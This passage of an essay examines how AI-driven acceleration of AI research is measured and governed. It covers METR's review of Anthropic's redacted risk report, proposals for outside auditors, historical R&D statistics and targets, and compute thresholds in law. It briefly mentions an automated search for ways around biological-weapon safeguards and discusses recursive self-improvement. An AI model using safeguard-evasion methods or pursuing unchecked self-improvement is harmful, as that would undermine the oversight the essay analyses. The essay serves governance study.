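Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A neutral person with access to both versions could have judged whether each redaction was necessary.

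Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. The company has reported that safety research used 6 per cent of its R&D compute in one week of July. Without the check, that figure still depends on the company's own classification.

Outsiders can check some of METR's work by testing Anthropic's public models and recalculating the index. Mowshowitz points out that someone who did this could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this interpretation hard to defend. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can test them too.

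Future releases will provide another check. Anthropic's earlier figures put the old pace at about 15 points a year on its index. At 1.9 times that pace, the best models should gain about 14 points in six months, instead of seven or eight. This check will take time, and it won't show what caused the acceleration. METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of it are among the redacted parts, so outsiders can't assess them.

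### Four ways to get the figures

METR's assessment is an example of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company. There are at least three alternatives:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Independence | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Best data, but the company chooses what to mention | None | The public sees what the company publishes |
| Embedded evaluators | Good, if the company grants their requests | Moderate, because they need to be invited back | Evaluators see much of it, the public sees less |
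| Confidential reports to government | Good, if officials can compel and check answers | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Officials |
| Estimates from public data | Rough, and blind to unreleased models | High | Everyone |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates what self-reporting can miss. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but "about two" would have been much more informative, especially since Anthropic treats a doubling as a danger threshold.

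METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Only someone who had read both the public and non-public versions could have found the difference between them, and this is the best argument for giving outsiders access.

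Evaluators who depend on companies for access have a reason to soften their criticism. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It has still criticised Anthropic several times. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, but a company less tolerant of criticism might have stopped inviting it.

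Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to measure how far AI has automated their research, and that estimates by outsiders would be "far less reliable". They also expect a company to be reluctant to share such figures if others don't, because it would worry about competitors, regulators and its reputation. A government can solve this by requiring the same report from every company at the same time. Companies would also have less reason to redact a report that their rivals would never see.

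Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could produce the full METR report, but only once and after the event. Regular reports would be more useful because officials could see a change in the trend. Those officials would need staff who understand the data, and they would need the kind of protection that American statisticians lacked in 2025.

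The best scheme would probably combine these arrangements. Evaluators inside each company could check the figures and send an unredacted report to a government body, and the public could receive the conclusions and a list of what was missing. Estimates from public data would still be useful, because a large gap between them and the official figures would be a reason to ask questions.

### Auditors by 31 December

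In the United States, outside checking is about to become more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety promises, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

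The word "must" overstates the obligation, since Faisal notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also quotes a description of it as nonbinding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until January to set standards for their internal controls, so they may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

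Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one signatory's work with outside evaluators. The company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so it has business to lose, though that doesn't make its work unreliable.

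An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a lot who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the rules:

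- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid them from a central fund.
- They sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Random assignment would be difficult in AI, where few organisations have the necessary skills. A central fund and repeated measurements would be much easier to arrange. The six companies could pay into the fund before their first audits.

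## How indicators have shaped policy: rankings, targets and legal thresholds

Governments have mostly used science statistics in rankings, which persuade people that a country is ahead or behind, and in targets, which commit a government to reaching a given value by a set date. AI laws and company policies also use triggers, which are values at which somebody must take an action agreed in advance. Triggers need more accurate figures than rankings, which can persuade people even when their figures are far off, because a small error can set off a trigger wrongly or stop it from going off when it should.

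### The technology gap

In the mid-1960s many European politicians feared that American firms would take over the most advanced industries. A 1965 study for the OECD by Christopher Freeman and Alison Young found that the United States had spent about four times as much on R&D in 1962 as five western European countries combined. Politicians mostly quoted this figure, although the gap in research staff was only a little over two to one. The spending gap was larger because European researchers were paid less and exchange rates exaggerated the difference.

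Italy's foreign minister proposed a technological Marshall Plan in 1966, and *The American Challenge*, a French book on the technology gap between Europe and the United States, became a bestseller the next year. Science ministers asked the OECD to investigate, and it compared countries by research spending, number of researchers, patents, innovations, payments for technology and trade in its studies of "gaps in technology". Godin credits the debate with giving the OECD the opportunity to develop the first worldwide indicators.

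The OECD found large differences, but it concluded in 1968 that research capacity alone did not explain them, and that market size and management quality also mattered. It then published a sequel that dealt mainly with how firms turn technology into products people need.

One of the rankings was also weak. The OECD had listed important innovations by country of origin, but it had no criteria for including or excluding them. Canada ranked low, and Canadians often cited this as proof that their country wasn't innovative. Another study ranked Canada higher.

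In *Making and Remaking the Measurement of Science and Technology*, Godin and Lane see competition between countries, especially the "gaps" between Europe and the United States, as the issue that shaped official statistics after the Second World War. The Cold War probably influenced these statistics more than Godin suggests, since he also describes studies of the gap between OECD countries and the Soviet Union.

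### Who is ahead in AI

People now make similar comparisons between the United States and China. Stanford's AI Index has a tool that combines dozens of indicators into a ranking of countries, with the United States first and China second. Separate indicators give a more mixed picture:

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Private investment in AI in 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
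| Share of AI patents granted in 2023 | 14% | 70% |
| Share of top AI researchers in 2022, by country of first degree | 18% | 47% |
| Total AI compute in 2026, as a ratio | 9 | 1 |

The first three rows come from the AI Index, the fourth from MacroPolo and the last from Parrack. Each row has an obvious weakness. For example, the investment figures leave out the Chinese government's funds, and Chinese patent subsidies make the patent count hard to interpret.

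Another popular figure is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The AI Index reported that the American lead on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by popular vote, shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead did shrink, but the percentages mean very little because Arena scores have no natural zero. If the best American model has 1,500 points and the best Chinese one has 1,475, the lead is 1.7 per cent. If the Arena had added 1,000 points to every score, the same lead would be 1 per cent. In both cases the American model would win about 54 per cent of contests between the two.

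American politicians use such comparisons to argue for speed, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. They can make this argument with almost any figures, because they can call for catching up if the country is behind and for protecting its lead if it is slightly ahead.

A lead can also be used to argue for slowing down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei concludes that a six-week delay is "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far too short for that, so Lifland wants a deal with China. The two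 disagree about how long it takes to make AI safe, which a ranking of countries cannot measure.

### Research as a share of national income

According to Godin, the British physicist J. D. Bernal was the first to suggest measuring a country's research budget as a percentage of its national income, in 1939. Bernal estimated that Britain spent about 0.1 per cent, the United States 0.6 per cent and the Soviet Union 0.8 per cent. He also thought Britain should spend between 0.5 and 1 per cent, so people have used the ratio as a target from the beginning.

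The OECD made the ratio of gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) to GDP famous, ranking countries by it in every statistical publication. It explained in 1984 that the ratio "is memorable", and added in 1992 that in politics "simplification can be a virtue". The United States was spending nearly 3 per cent in the early 1960s, and 3 per cent gradually became the level other countries hoped to reach. The OECD also promoted a target of 20 per cent for basic research's share of R&D funds, a figure people have suggested since Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Economists have never agreed on the best level for either ratio.

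In March 2002, EU leaders meeting in Barcelona set a goal of approaching 3 per cent by 2010, with two thirds of the money coming from business. When 2010 came they moved the date to 2020. For the EU's current 27 members, the results were roughly:

| Year | R&D as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 2.2% |

At the average rate since 2002, the EU would need over 40 more years to reach 3 per cent. Governments didn't control the spending they had promised, since most of it comes from businesses. The ratio also depends heavily on a country's industries. A software or drug company typically spends a much larger share of its sales on research than a food company, so a government would have to change what its economy produces to raise the ratio much. Countries that missed the target faced no penalty.

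A ratio can also change because of its denominator. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there, and its ratio of R&D spending to GDP fell from about 1.5 to 1.2 per cent. In 2020, GDP fell across Europe and the ratio rose. If a country spends 2.2 per cent of GDP on research, and GDP falls by 5 per cent while research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 2.3 per cent.

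The goal may still have done some good. Many members adopted national targets, and a few, including Germany, passed 3 per cent, though nobody knows what they would have spent without the goal.

### How Britain met its target by counting again

In 2017 the British government promised to raise R&D spending to 2.4 per cent of GDP by 2027. The official figure was then about 1.7 per cent. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics found that firms were claiming tax relief on far more R&D than they reported in its business survey. The survey included too few small firms. When the statisticians gave small firms more weight, their estimate of business R&D in 2020 rose from about £27 billion to about £43 billion.

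Adding a similar correction of about £16 billion to the old 2019 total of £38.5 billion gives roughly £54 billion, or 2.4 per cent of GDP, so Britain appeared to have met its target eight years early. Later estimates, which also changed the figures for universities, put the ratio between 2.5 and 3 per cent.

Statisticians had plenty of warning that their surveys undercounted R&D in small firms. Godin traces the problem to the early 1950s, when R. N. Anthony's survey for the US Department of Defense concentrated on laboratories with more than about 15 staff. Later surveys covered all the big firms but only a sample of the smaller ones, if any. Researchers who looked more closely at small and medium-sized firms found four times as many person-years of R&D as the government surveys had.

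The tax records were an imperfect check because some firms claimed relief on work that didn't qualify. The tax authority later estimated that error and fraud made up about a sixth of the cost of the relief in 2020–21. But the gap between the survey and the tax records was too large for invalid claims to explain most of it.

The revision took away campaigners' best argument for more research funding, even though it had not increased the amount of research being done. Ministers kept a separate promise to spend £20 billion a year of public money on R&D. A government can measure that spending from its own accounts, so the target is much harder to meet by accident. A cap on the share of compute that AI companies use for capabilities research would be more like the 2.4 per cent target, since a company could meet it by reclassifying its computing jobs.

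### Persuasion or information

Godin thinks these statistics have mainly been used to persuade, and lists their uses as "rhetorically displaying national performance", lobbying for funds and setting targets. *Making Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (Godin, 2009) draws on analysts who treat policy-making as a process of argument instead of a rational choice between options. The 3 per cent goal fits this view well, since it was a round number borrowed from the richest country and remained the goal after two missed deadlines.

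The case for the figures is that they made budgets and comparisons possible. Even by Godin's account, budget offices first wanted R&D totals for a practical reason, because they thought spending was growing too fast. Since the 2008 revision of the international rules for national accounts, statisticians have also counted R&D as investment, so they need the surveys to calculate GDP. The OECD claimed that outsiders would miss its statistics before anything else it did. Godin calls this self-congratulatory, but it is probably close to the truth.

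The technology gap and the British revision both support the statisticians' case. Comparable figures allowed the OECD to reject the simplest explanation of America's lead, and the British campaigners lost an argument when the figure was revised. Godin is right about how governments chose their targets, but people who use a figure to persuade others also have to accept corrections to it.

### Compute thresholds in law

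Lawmakers have used training compute as a trigger in at least three places:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, incident reports | Duties began in August 2025 |
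| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Public safety information, incident reports | In effect since January 2026 |

A model that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold, and can then argue that the model does not pose those risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. This combination is sensible because compute is easy to check early, and judgement can correct the mistakes the threshold causes.

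The American order set its main threshold above the estimated compute of any model at the time, so that it would apply to the next generation. It set a lower threshold for biological models because they need much less compute. Both were placeholders until the Commerce Department could define something better. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and his administration described Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation. Better measurement would not have saved the threshold, because the dispute was about whether to regulate at all.

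In 2024 California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26-operation threshold and so doesn't address that objection. The new law requires less of developers, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

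Both laws allow for change. The Commission can adjust the European threshold without new legislation. Its July 2025 guidelines kept the 10^25 threshold and added a lower one, 10^23, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

A federal law could still override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei's view that any federal bill should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

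### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Passing a compute threshold requires no opinion about whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic has a trigger that tries to measure danger more directly, by how fast AI is improving. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework in which the company sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, a model can meet the threshold for automated R&D if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold can also be met by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

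- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

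Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years of progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so in a year at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). METR calculated a speed of 1.97 times normal from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. At that speed, effective compute would grow about 76-fold in a year. No existing measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish 76-fold from 81-fold growth.

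Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that it had been crossed required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress at its old speed when it would otherwise have fallen by half. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but progress would not be speeding up. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

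### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened at least once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the behaviour of its current models.

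Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom. The public learned of it from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion in total. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a document, which may explain why Anthropic disclosed the decision there.

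Cotra had gone further on 6 November, concluding from METR's public report and the wording of the policy that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Cotra argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

METR was more cautious, and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra's and METR's views conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra was writing about the whole year to October and METR's review was about July. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's range of estimates is too wide to prove it.

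The day before its announcement, Anthropic had stated in a system card that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since the system card describes a single model and the announcement describes where the company's research is heading.

### What Anthropic did next

A trigger, strictly defined, requires somebody to act, but this one requires Anthropic to do rather little. The policy's plans for the threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks of how the company's models behave. Anthropic was already working on several of these. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one, an automated search for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, on 6 October, five weeks before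 it declared the threshold met.

The firmest new duty is external review, which applies when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need. At least one external reviewer must then see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. Anthropic has also promised to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

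*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to admit such limits than to maintain promises it would break. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that required much greater sacrifices. Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough.

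Judgement seems to have driven these decisions more than measurement. The measurements hardly changed between August, when Anthropic reported less than a doubling, and November, when it declared the threshold met. The company's expectations did change, and its forecasts are among the evidence that METR could not publish. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the training was delayed because he wanted better security and alignment, not because of any incident, and he doesn't mention the threshold.

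Anthropic had also been moving in this direction for some time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company was already planning in October to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027. The threshold may still have influenced the delay, since the same executives were considering both in the same weeks.

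The threshold was also useful because it forced the company to give a yes-or-no answer that outsiders could dispute. Without it, METR would have had no claim to review, and Cotra would have had no wording to apply.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls on Congress to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement under such rules. Anthropic changed its own definition in April and again in July, and few legislatures could revise a law that often. A court could check a claim about observed progress against a company's records, but a claim about expected progress depends on the company's own forecasts, which it could lower to avoid the speed limit.
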